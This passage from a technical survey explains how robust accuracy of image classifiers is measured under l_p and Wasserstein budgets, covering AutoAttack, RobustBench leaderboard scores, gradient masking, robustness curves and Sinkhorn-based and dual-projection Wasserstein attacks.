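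The left-hand inequality places every Wasserstein ball inside an l_1 ball. For the CIFAR-10 image with a total mass of 1,444, the Wasserstein ball of radius 0.005 fits inside an l_1 ball of radius 14.4, not much larger than the customary l_1 budget of 12. A classifier that is correct throughout the l_1 ball of radius 12 around this image is also correct throughout the Wasserstein ball of radius about 0.0042. Correctness throughout a Wasserstein ball does not guarantee correctness throughout an l_p ball of any radius, because every l_p ball includes images with a different total mass.

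### The effect of pixel noise

Lager, Mordant and Moscovich (2026), in *Quantifying the noise sensitivity of the Wasserstein metric for images*, calculate how far random noise moves an image in Wasserstein distance. They take an n by n image with a total mass of 1, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and subtract the noise's mean so that the total doesn't change. Noise can push values below zero, so they extend the distance by counting negative brightness in one image as positive brightness in the other. For two noisy copies of the same image, they prove that the expected distance with p = 1 lies between

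nσ/√π and (2√2 · log₂n + 1/√2) · nσ/√π

Distances in these formulas are in image widths, and multiplying by n converts them to pixels. The formulas apply to a grid whose opposite edges are joined. If only one of the two images is noisy, both bounds fall by a factor of √2.

For a 32 by 32 image with a mean value of 0.47, noise with a standard deviation of one 8-bit step gives an expected Wasserstein distance between about 0.003 and 0.05. The lower figure follows from l_1 ≤ 2W. The upper figure allows for patches where the noise is mostly positive or mostly negative, so that some brightness has to travel further than the next pixel. On average, this noise takes up at least two thirds of a 0.005 budget, and noise with twice the standard deviation exceeds it.

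With p = 2, the Wasserstein distance grows with the square root of σ, so quadrupling the noise only doubles it, while the Euclidean distance quadruples. Lager and colleagues confirmed the square-root growth on 32 by 32 microscopy images. They consider it an advantage in electron microscopy, where images are very noisy and the task is to tell them apart. It is less of an advantage for a small budget around one image, because the distance rises most steeply when σ is near zero.

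For p above 1, they also found that adding noise can bring two different images closer together. Suppose two images each have a single bright spot, and the spots are 16 pixels apart. With p = 2, each move counts as its distance squared, so moving a unit of brightness the full 16 pixels counts as 256, while sixteen one-pixel moves count as 16 in total. Noise between the spots makes shorter moves possible, because brightness from the first spot can move to nearby noise peaks while noise peaks near the second spot supply the brightness needed there. With p = 1, the long move and the sixteen short ones count the same, so splitting the move doesn't reduce the total.

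### The cost of shifts, rotations and blurs

Small shifts, rotations and blurs were the motivation for the Wasserstein threat model, because they can be barely visible and still large in l_p norms. Hu and colleagues measured their Wasserstein cost, averaged over each test set:

| Change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 5% of the width | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift by 10% | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Shift by 20% | 4.2 | 3.7 |
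| Rotation by 5° | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Rotation by 10° | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Rotation by 20° | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Gaussian blur, 3 pixels wide | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Gaussian blur, 5 pixels wide | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Gaussian blur, 7 pixels wide | 1.6 | 2.2 |

These costs can be compared with a budget only if both are in the same units. Hu and colleagues report most of their attack results at radii multiplied by the number of pixels, so 100 on CIFAR-10 means about 0.1. The costs in the table can't be on that scale. Shifting a digit with empty margins by one pixel moves all of its mass by one pixel, which costs exactly 1 before any multiplication, so a shift of 5% of an MNIST image's width, or 1.4 pixels, costs about 1.4. For colour images, Hu and colleagues also add up the distances for three channels, each with its own total set to 1, while Wu and colleagues use one total for all three. On Wu and colleagues' scale, the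 CIFAR-10 costs would be roughly a third as large.

Even after that correction, the smallest change on CIFAR-10 has a Wasserstein distance of about 0.27, while the budgets used there mostly run from 0.005 to 0.1. For an image with empty margins, a budget of 0.1 allows a shift of a tenth of a pixel, and 0.005 allows a two-hundredth. The transformations that motivated the threat model therefore appear to lie outside the balls researchers have used on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the largest budget, 0.5, allows the average three-pixel blur and is barely enough for a 5-degree rotation, but it doesn't allow a shift by a whole pixel.

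Texture reduces the Wasserstein distance between an image and its shifted copy, but not enough to fit the budget. In the image with one-pixel stripes alternating between 0.25 and 0.75, a one-pixel shift moves half of the mass to the next stripe, which gives a distance of 0.5. This is small compared with the 44 pixels between opposite corners, but it is a hundred times the budget of 0.005.

The Wasserstein distance does increase sensibly as these changes grow. When the shift on MNIST went from 5% to 20% of the width, the Wasserstein distance also rose about fourfold, while the l_2 distance only doubled. Hu and colleagues used radii of 1 or more in some attacks, which would cover the milder changes in the table. They see the shortfall mainly as a problem of defence, because adversarial training doesn't yet protect a large enough radius.

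Raising the radius to 1 would admit a one-pixel shift, but it would also let the attacker move every unit of brightness one pixel in whichever direction does the most harm, or move a tenth of the brightness ten pixels. In a real shift, rotation or blur, the movement varies smoothly across the image, so Hu and colleagues suggest adding a smoothness condition to the threat model. The most direct condition they considered makes the set of allowed images non-convex, which would make it much harder to search.

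Two further details affect how photographs compare with the budget:

- A shifted or rotated photograph usually loses some content at its edges. Its total mass then changes, so the corrected definition excludes it at every radius unless someone rescales its brightness.
- The cost of a change depends on resolution. Enlarging an image from 32 to 224 pixels across makes the same visible shift seven times as expensive, because the brightness crosses seven times as many pixels. Wu and colleagues used budgets of 0.001 to 0.005 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the ImageNet budgets were much stricter about shifts of the same visible size.

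### A Wasserstein ball around the whole dataset

Papers on "Wasserstein robustness" often use the distance to compare whole datasets rather than individual images, and the mass that moves is probability. Each of N labelled images starts with a probability of 1/N, and the attacker may replace the dataset with any distribution of labelled images within a Wasserstein distance δ of it. The distance probability moves from one labelled image to another is the l_p distance between the images, or infinity if their labels differ, since the attacker can't alter labels. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) credits this threat model to Staib and Jegelka (2017) and to Sinha and colleagues (2018).

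The exponent p determines how freely the attacker can divide the budget among images. For example, an attacker might have ten test images and a budget δ of 8/255, measured in l_inf distance. With p = 1, δ limits the average change, so the attacker can leave nine images alone and change the tenth by 80/255. With p = 2, δ limits the root mean square change, so the tenth image can change by about 25/255. As p goes to infinity, the distance becomes W-infinity, the furthest that any probability has to travel, and every image must stay within 8/255 of its original. The attacker then does best by finding the worst altered version of each image separately, as in the ordinary per-image threat model. Mądry and colleagues minimise the resulting average loss in adversarial training.

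For finite p, the attacker has all the per-image options and more, so robust accuracy cannot be higher. Bai and colleagues measured the difference on leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. At an l_inf budget of 8/255, average accuracy was 57.7% against AutoAttack, a standard suite of per-image attacks, and 45.5% when the attacker could distribute the same budget across images with p = 2. At an l_2 budget of 0.5, it fell from 75.8% to 61.7%.

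These drops appeared only when the attack used none of its budget on images the network already misclassified. With a more common loss function, the p = 2 attack left l_inf accuracy at 79.0%, higher than under the per-image attack. Since the p = 2 budget allows every per-image attack, the search must have missed stronger attacks.

An attacker can also split one image's probability between several altered versions. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* does this by choosing the shares for all images together, whereas earlier attacks gave each image's whole probability to a single version. Splitting is useful when the remaining budget is enough to move only part of an image's probability to a misclassified version.

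The other reason for putting a ball around a training set is to bound accuracy on new images. If the ball contains the distribution that the training images came from, worst-case accuracy within the ball is a lower bound on accuracy for new images from that distribution. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) contrasts the Wasserstein distance with two common measures, Kullback–Leibler divergence and total variation, which do not account for how far apart the images are.

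It is difficult to know how large that ball must be. Bai and colleagues use a known result that the expected distance between N sampled images and the distribution they come from is at most K·N^(−1/n), where n is the number of values per image and K doesn't depend on N. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, N^(−1/n) is 0.996, so the bound is barely lower than for a single image. Bai and colleagues also cite work that avoids the dependence on n under extra assumptions.

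## Measuring robust accuracy under an l_p budget

When an attack such as PGD finds a misclassified image in the perturbation set, anyone can check the result. But an attack can miss such images, so the share of test images still classified correctly under the attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Croce and colleagues show in the RobustBench documentation that measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. They tested a robust network from 2019 on 50 CIFAR-10 images, and it labelled 46 of the unaltered images correctly. At 8/255, an ordinary PGD attack left 29 of the 50 correct (58%). With the same network, images and budget, an improved version of PGD left 27, and adding an attack with a different loss reduced the count to 26 (52%).

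A fixed correction can't make a PGD score reliable, because the amount by which PGD overstates robust accuracy varies between models. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list scores for four robust ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images at a budget of 4/255. Replacing 100 steps of PGD with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-101 from 46.5% to 42.2%, but that of a Swin-L only from 63.9% to 62.3%.

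### Gradient masking

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it can fail when the gradient is zero or misleading, even if misclassified images lie close by. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke a series of defences that depended on it, and their paper is the standard reference.

The scale of a network's outputs can be enough to cause gradient masking. A classifier gives each class a score and uses exponentials to turn the scores into probabilities. If there are two classes and the correct one leads by 20, the wrong class gets a probability of about two in a billion, and the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks by the same factor. If all the scores are ten times larger, the lead is 200 and the probability is about 10^−87, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no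 direction to follow. Scaling the scores does not change any image's label, so the classifier is no more robust.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero in Controlling Neural Level Sets, a 2019 defence. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work again. An attack using cross-entropy left the network with 79.67% accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%. An attack whose loss does not depend on the scale of the scores reduced accuracy to 41.16%.

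A more recent case is MeanSparse, a 2024 defence that takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations in its internal features. On RobustBench, it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 1.57 points more than the same network without MeanSparse. The score fell to 73.10% when the attack computed gradients using a smooth stand-in for the added operation, a technique from Athalye and colleagues. That is slightly below the original network's 73.71%, so the apparent gain came from the attack's failure. When the MeanSparse developers ran the same test on a second network, the score fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% without MeanSparse. *VanillaBench*, a July survey by Bunzel (2026), still gives 75.28% as the best result on CIFAR-10.

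Even a corrected estimate of robust accuracy is sometimes too high. k-Winners-Take-All, a defence from 2020, had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and 30 restarts of one of its component attacks helped lower it to 7.40%.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that researchers would not have to tune an attack to each new defence. They had found that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could test their defences badly.

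**APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically and uses cross-entropy as its loss. With plain PGD, a badly chosen step size can make a weak classifier look robust. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the l_inf ball, and checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, the first checks come after about 22, 41 and 57 steps, and later checks are more frequent. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped rising and the step size was not cut recently. After halving, it restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. APGD-CE beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks. It was also the strongest component against defences that add randomness to the classifier.

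**APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The basic version, the difference of logits ratio, is

DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the loss, so the attack still has a gradient to follow where cross-entropy has none. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss to target each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

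**FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary) searches for the misclassified image nearest to the original. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, moves towards it, and repeats. It uses the gradients of the class scores, so it still works when the probabilities have reached 0 or 1. It can succeed on images where attacks that try to increase the loss fail, but it needs usable score gradients.

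**Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes inside the ball and keeps those that bring the image closer to misclassification, using up to 5,000 queries per image. It is usually the weakest of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, but it can break a defence whose misleading gradients cause the other three to fail.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives the accuracy of five networks, in per cent, under each attack. The budgets are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 or slightly less on CIFAR-10. Bilateral Adversarial Training is a defence from 2019.

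| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Controlling Neural Level Sets, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Bilateral Adversarial Training, CIFAR-10 | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
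| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

FAB was the strongest single attack on two of these networks, but it found no adversarial examples against k-Winners-Take-All, where Square did best. Square was also the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks in the study. APGD-DLR was the most dependable attack, never more than 12 points behind the best on any network, while APGD-CE was once 89 points behind. In all five rows, the combined score is lower than any single attack's score because the attacks succeed on different images.

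Across 49 networks without randomness, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in every case but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. In the exception, the original figure was 0.03 points lower and came from an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it finds the worst case.

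Researchers don't always apply that minimum. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB as too weak to matter for the networks it evaluates and uses a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images. Its scores are about half a point above the leaderboard's. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, test with the fast gradient sign method, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, all of which rely on gradients. Their best MNIST network keeps 52.9% accuracy under PGD at an ε of 0.20, a result they describe as empirical rather than certified. A gradient-free test such as Square would be a useful addition, because Square often found more adversarial examples on MNIST than the gradient attacks did.

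### RobustBench and its current scores

RobustBench tests submitted networks with AutoAttack and ranks them. To keep this test meaningful, Croce and colleagues accept only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences outside these limits often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. Even a defence within the limits can overfit to AutoAttack, so Croce and colleagues also invite attacks designed for a particular network. The site lists the best known robust accuracy next to AutoAttack's figure and ranks networks by the former. MeanSparse dropped below its own base network under this ranking.

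As of April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 leaderboard at l_inf 8/255 was 73.71%, for a 2024 network with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still lists it first, and Bunzel found no CIFAR-10 entry newer than 2024. A normally trained network on the same leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

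For ImageNet at l_inf 4/255, the highest robust accuracy in the model list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software is 59.68%, from a network with a clean accuracy of 78.62%. That network dates from December 2023, and the newest entry in the ImageNet list dates from September 2024.

Earlier leading scores on CIFAR-10 were 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, 59.53% for the best entry of 2019, 65.87% for 2020 and 71.07% for 2023. On ImageNet, the best listed network from 2019 has 29.22% and the best from 2020 has 38.14%. These scores were measured under the leaderboard's attacks and are often lower than those in the original papers. Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, had a reported score of 47.04%.

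Robust networks still have lower clean accuracy than normally trained ones. Bunzel compared networks of the same or a closely related design and found that the robust ones were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet at these l_inf budgets.

A leading score can overstate the true robust accuracy, usually by an unknown amount. One older CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench is an exception because it comes with a certificate, a proof that covers the whole perturbation set. The certificate guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and the model scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so the true figure is known to within 0.4 points. The top entry's score of 73.71% is listed without such a lower bound.

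### Minimum-norm attacks and robustness curves

AutoAttack tests one ε at a time. For each image, a minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier fail, and records its size. If the attack finds a misclassified image at distance 5/255 from the original, the classifier isn't robust on the original at a budget of 5/255 or more. The recorded distance is an upper bound on the true minimum, because the attack may miss a smaller change.

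One run of such an attack gives an estimate for every budget. The estimated robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images whose recorded distance is greater than ε, with a distance of 0 for images that the classifier already gets wrong. This share starts at the clean accuracy and never rises as ε grows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed describing classifiers by a curve of this kind instead of a single point, but it plots the error rate, so its curves rise.

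Two classifiers' curves of robust accuracy against epsilon can cross. Suppose classifiers A and B both label ten test images correctly. For A, the smallest change that causes an error is 5/255 on eight images and 20/255 on the other two. For B, it is 2/255 on five images and 12/255 on the other five.

| Budget | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 20% | 50% |
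| 16/255 | 20% | 0% |

Classifier A looks twice as robust as B at 4/255, B looks more than twice as robust as A at 8/255, and only A has nonzero robust accuracy at 16/255. Reporting only one of these budgets could therefore make either classifier look more robust.

Real networks change places in the same way. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained with different methods. Converted from error rates to robust accuracies, their PGD results were:

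| l_inf budget | Adversarial training | Training on a provable bound | Margin training plus adversarial training | Margin training for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255, all budgets that papers on CIFAR-10 were using at the time. The ranking of training methods can therefore depend on the choice of budget. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness that Risse and colleagues reviewed from three leading conferences, 12 gave results for a single budget. The table isn't a guide to which training method is best today, because the networks had only two convolutional layers and the scores come from PGD alone.

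They also proved that there is no limit to how often the order can change. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there exist a dataset and two classifiers such that one is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second.

A curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size can also reveal that a network has overfitted to its training budget ε. If training pushes the decision boundary just past ε, robust accuracy is high at ε but drops sharply at slightly larger budgets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, Risse and colleagues saw the curves change slope at about the training budget, which they take as a possible sign of this overfitting.

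### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

A weak attack produces a curve that overstates robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (July 2026) combined seven minimum-norm attacks, much as AutoAttack combines fixed-budget ones. The seven include a version of APGD that shrinks its radius after each success and widens it after each failure. They also ran the attacks from random starting points and aimed them at specific wrong classes. For each image, they kept the smallest distance any attack had found. The resulting curve, which they call the attack frontier, is the lowest the pool can produce.

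Running the whole pool of attacks on each new network would take a lot of compute, so Scionis and colleagues looked for a selection that needed less. They measured compute in queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network, and scored a selection by how close its curve came to the frontier. Starting from zero queries, their procedure repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack improved the average score most per extra query. It produced ensembles that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They chose the ensembles using 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each network and norm.

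The table shows on how many of those 13 networks the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, first over the whole curve and then at the usual budget alone. The last column shows how much lower the ensemble's robust accuracy was at that budget, on average.

| Norm | Whole curve | Customary budget | Average reduction in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points |
| l_2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points |
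| l_inf | 10 | 5 | −0.2 points |

AutoAttack therefore remained slightly stronger at the customary l_inf budgets, which most published scores use. The comparison over whole curves is also indirect. AutoAttack produces no curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at about ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. They then scored both methods against a frontier built from their own attacks, and the two methods often differed by less than one percentage point. Every attack in the pool uses gradients, and they acknowledge that the pool can't fairly test a defence that masks gradients. AutoAttack includes Square to test such defences.

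They obtained their evidence on rankings by running AutoAttack at ten different budgets, so it doesn't depend on the new ensembles. Under l_2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. Under l_inf on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. Some of these moves probably involve near ties, especially at budgets so large that most networks score close to zero.

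To rank defences without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues compare areas under the curves. For each image, they take the largest distance that any defence in the group achieves. They draw the curve for this imaginary best defence and divide each real defence's area by its area. Under l_inf on CIFAR-10, a network from 2020 comes first with 87.7%, ahead of two newer ones with 83.8% and 83.7%. At 8/255, the same network ranks third under AutoAttack, with 66.5% robust accuracy against 67.8% for both newer ones, so its lead in area must come from other budgets.

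Using the area avoids picking an arbitrary budget, but giving large and small budgets equal weight is also a choice. In the example of A and B, the area under each curve is the average distance, which is 8/255 for A and 7/255 for B. A therefore has the larger area, even though its robust accuracy at 8/255 is much lower than B's. For someone who cares about a particular budget, the curve's value at that budget is more useful than the area.

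Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, because more queries could only lower the new curve. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but it doesn't prove that the established defence is better. Both curves are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack could still lower the established one.

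### What a score at 8/255 supports

The leading CIFAR-10 score at l_inf 8/255 is 73.71%, measured on 10,000 test images. The network misclassified 632 of the unaltered images. For 1,997 more, the attacks found an altered version within the budget that it misclassified. These 2,629 failures are certain. The attacks found nothing for the remaining 7,371, but that doesn't prove that the network is robust on any of them. Its true robust accuracy on this test set is therefore at most 73.71%.

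The score of 73.71% at 8/255 is also an upper bound at larger budgets such as 10/255, because robust accuracy can't rise as the ball grows. At 4/255, the only ceiling is the clean accuracy of 93.68%. The score gives no floor there either, because it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy at 8/255.

If new images come from the same source as the test set, the same attacks should leave a similar share correctly classified. With 10,000 images, the margin of error from sampling is about 0.9 points either way at the 95% level. With 1,000 images it is about 3 points, which may explain why the Swin-L that scored 62.3% in the comparison by Reznik and colleagues scores 59.56% on RobustBench, where ImageNet tests use 5,000 images. These margins account only for the choice of images, not for adversarial examples the attacks failed to find. They also assume that nobody has tuned a defence to the test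 set, but researchers have compared defences on the same CIFAR-10 test images for years.

The 73.71% score is an average over images, not the probability that the network will withstand an attack on a particular new photograph. Someone who knows the photograph's correct label can run the attacks on it. If one succeeds, it proves that the network can be fooled on that image, but even if they all fail, another attack within the same budget might still succeed.

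## Measuring robust accuracy under a Wasserstein budget

PGD can also estimate robust accuracy under a Wasserstein budget, but projecting onto the perturbation set is much harder than under an l_p norm. The first published attack approximated this projection so roughly that its estimates of robust accuracy were far too high.

### Why the projection is hard

Suppose a gradient step proposes an image w. Under l_inf, each value of w can be clipped on its own. Under a Wasserstein budget, whether a pixel can keep its new value depends on where the extra brightness comes from and on how much of the budget the other pixels are using. To find the nearest allowed image z, the attack must also find a transport plan Π that turns the original x into z:

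minimise over z and Π: ½ · (l_2 distance between w and z)²

subject to: row i of Π adds up to x_i, column j adds up to z_j, and the total cost of Π is at most ε

The transport plan has one entry for every pair of pixels in the same colour channel. Across all three channels, that makes about three million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and 7.5 billion for an ImageNet crop. Wu and colleagues note that the ImageNet plan doesn't fit in the memory of most GPUs. PGD has to solve for a new plan at every step, for every image.

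### Projected Sinkhorn

Wong and colleagues made the problem manageable by solving an approximate version, a method they call projected Sinkhorn. They add a term to the quantity being minimised:

γ · (sum over all i and j of Π_ij · log Π_ij)

This is the negative of the plan's entropy. It is lower when each pixel spreads its brightness over many destinations than when it sends everything to one, and γ sets how much the spreading counts. With this term, the best plan always has the form

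Π_ij = exp(α_i) · exp(−ψ · C_ij − 1) · exp(β_j)

where C_ij is the distance from pixel i to pixel j. The α's, the β's and ψ are dual variables, which act as prices on the constraints. Each source pixel has an α, each destination has a β, and ψ is the price of transport. One CIFAR-10 channel therefore has 2,049 unknowns instead of a million. A higher ψ makes long moves rarer.

The algorithm updates the dual variables in turn, holding the others fixed:

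1. It sets each α_i so that row i adds up to x_i.
2. It sets each β_j to the value that best balances the total of column j against the proposed brightness w_j.
3. It adjusts ψ by one step of Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations, to bring the plan's cost towards the budget.

When the values stop changing, the new image is z_j = w_j − γ · β_j. The method is named after the Sinkhorn iteration, an older procedure that alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table until both have the required totals.

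To save more time and memory, Wong and colleagues let each pixel's brightness move only within the 5 by 5 window around it. The transport plan for a CIFAR-10 image then has 76,800 entries. Every image found this way is inside the full Wasserstein ball, because a plan with only short moves is still a valid plan. But the window excludes some images that the ball allows. Hu and colleagues point out that it rules out any shift of more than two pixels.

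On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered a standard network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% at a radius of 0.1. Wong and colleagues then used the attack for adversarial training. The resulting network scored 80.7% on clean images and 76% under attack at the same radius, so an attacker seemed able to lower its accuracy by less than five percentage points.

### Unused budget and clipped pixels

The 76% figure was far too high, partly because the attack did not use its full budget. Hu and colleagues found that it often used less than half. When Wu and colleagues ran it on 100 MNIST digits with a budget of 0.5, the altered digits were an average distance of only 0.11 from the originals.

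They also tested the projection by itself, on two random 20 by 20 images at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797. Projecting one image onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should give an image at a distance of exactly 0.5. Projected Sinkhorn gave a distance of 0.267, which rose to 0.437 when they weakened the entropy term as far as was numerically possible. With a radius of 1, the image was already inside the ball and should not have changed, but the algorithm moved it closer, to distances between 0.356 and 0.555.

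The entropy term causes this error. When w is close to x, the squared distance in the objective is nearly zero, so the entropy term dominates and the plan moves some of every pixel's brightness to its neighbours. Much of this movement raises the plan's cost without changing the image, as when two equally bright neighbouring pixels swap a tenth of their brightness. Small gradient steps hardly helped the attack, because each projection pulled the image back towards the original.

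The other fault was in how the attack kept pixel values valid. Projected Sinkhorn can return values above 1, which Wong and colleagues clipped. Rescaling a clipped image to its original total spreads the lost brightness over the other pixels. Suppose an MNIST digit has a total mass of 100. Clipping one unit from one pixel and rescaling is like moving 1% of the mass from that pixel to the rest of the digit. If the average distance is eight pixels, this can add 0.08 to the Wasserstein distance. The old attack left so much of its budget unused that its clipped images rarely left the ball, but clipping pushed the images from stronger attacks well outside it.

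Hu and colleagues therefore built the pixel limit into the projection. Their constrained Sinkhorn method adds a dual variable for each pixel, which stays at zero unless the pixel reaches its maximum brightness. The method stops only when the plan's cost is no more than 1% over budget and the total brightness is within 1% of the original. The extra constraint raised the running time on the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes. Starting each projection from the dual variables of the previous one cut it to 38 minutes.

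This made the attack valid but not stronger. The average radius needed to fool a standard MNIST network rose from 0.443 to 0.460. Better gradient steps did strengthen the attack, reducing that radius to 0.135.

Wong and colleagues used the sign of the gradient, so every pixel moved by the same amount. A Wasserstein attack depends on differences in gradient between nearby pixels, and taking the sign discards most of them. Hu and colleagues instead changed each pixel in proportion to its gradient, which is the usual l_2 step. They also made the steps much larger, up to 6% of the image's total mass at a single pixel.

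The table shows the percentage accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues trained to resist Wasserstein attacks. Each budget is a radius multiplied by the number of pixels.

| Attack | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 81 | 77 |
| Larger steps | 81 | 78 | 70 | 55 | 23 | 0 |
| Larger l_2 steps | 76 | 58 | 35 | 20 | 9 | 0 |

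At a table value of 100, accuracy falls from 82% to 20%. Hu and colleagues don't say how they count the pixels of a colour image, so the corresponding radius is uncertain. It is 0.098 if they count 1,024 positions and 0.033 if they count all 3,072 colour values.

The instructions in their released code, *improved_wasserstein* (Hu, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2020), include a sample log with a radius of 0.005 at step 5 of 400. If the steps are equal, the radius would reach 0.4 at the last step. The highest table value, 1000, is 0.98 by the first count and 0.33 by the second, so the second fits the log better. This is weak evidence, since the log doesn't identify the dataset or show that the steps are equal.

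Either way, the earlier result is wrong. Robust accuracy can't increase with the radius, so a network with 20% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.033 or 0.098 can't have 76% at 0.1.

### Exact projection by bisection

Wu and colleagues avoided the difficult projection by adjusting the transport plan Π directly, instead of adjusting the image and then looking for a plan that produces it. The column sums of Π give the pixel values of the altered image. Two conditions remain: row i must sum to x_i with no negative entries, and the total transport cost must stay within the budget.

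A gradient step produces a proposed plan G, which usually breaks both conditions. The nearest plan that satisfies them depends on a single unknown, the multiplier λ on the transport cost. Once λ is fixed, the algorithm can handle each row separately. It subtracts λ · C_ij from every entry and then projects each row onto a simplex, the set of non-negative lists with a given total. To project a row, it subtracts the same amount from every entry and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the row adds up to x_i.

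For example, take a pixel of brightness 0.5 that can keep its brightness or send it one or two pixels away. The gradient step proposes entries of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 for these options, and the transport budget is 0.1. Three prices give these results:

| Price λ | Entries after the price | Stays | Moves one pixel | Moves two pixels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
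| 0.3 | 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The first value of λ is too low, because the plan goes over budget, and the second is too high. At the value halfway between them, the plan uses the budget exactly. Bisection repeats this for the whole image, halving the range of possible values each time, and usually needs about 15 rounds to find λ to four decimal places. Wu and colleagues call the method dual projection. They first tried a general algorithm that alternately projects onto the two conditions, but it converged too slowly.

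Dual projection is exact for the constraints it imposes, apart from rounding. It still uses the 5 by 5 window, and like any PGD attack, it can fail to find misclassified images.

### The Frank–Wolfe attack

Their other attack uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which needs no projection. At step t, the method approximates the loss as linear near the current plan, finds the allowed plan that maximizes this approximation, and moves 2/(t+1) of the way towards it. The search stays within the allowed set without projection because a mixture of two allowed plans is also allowed.

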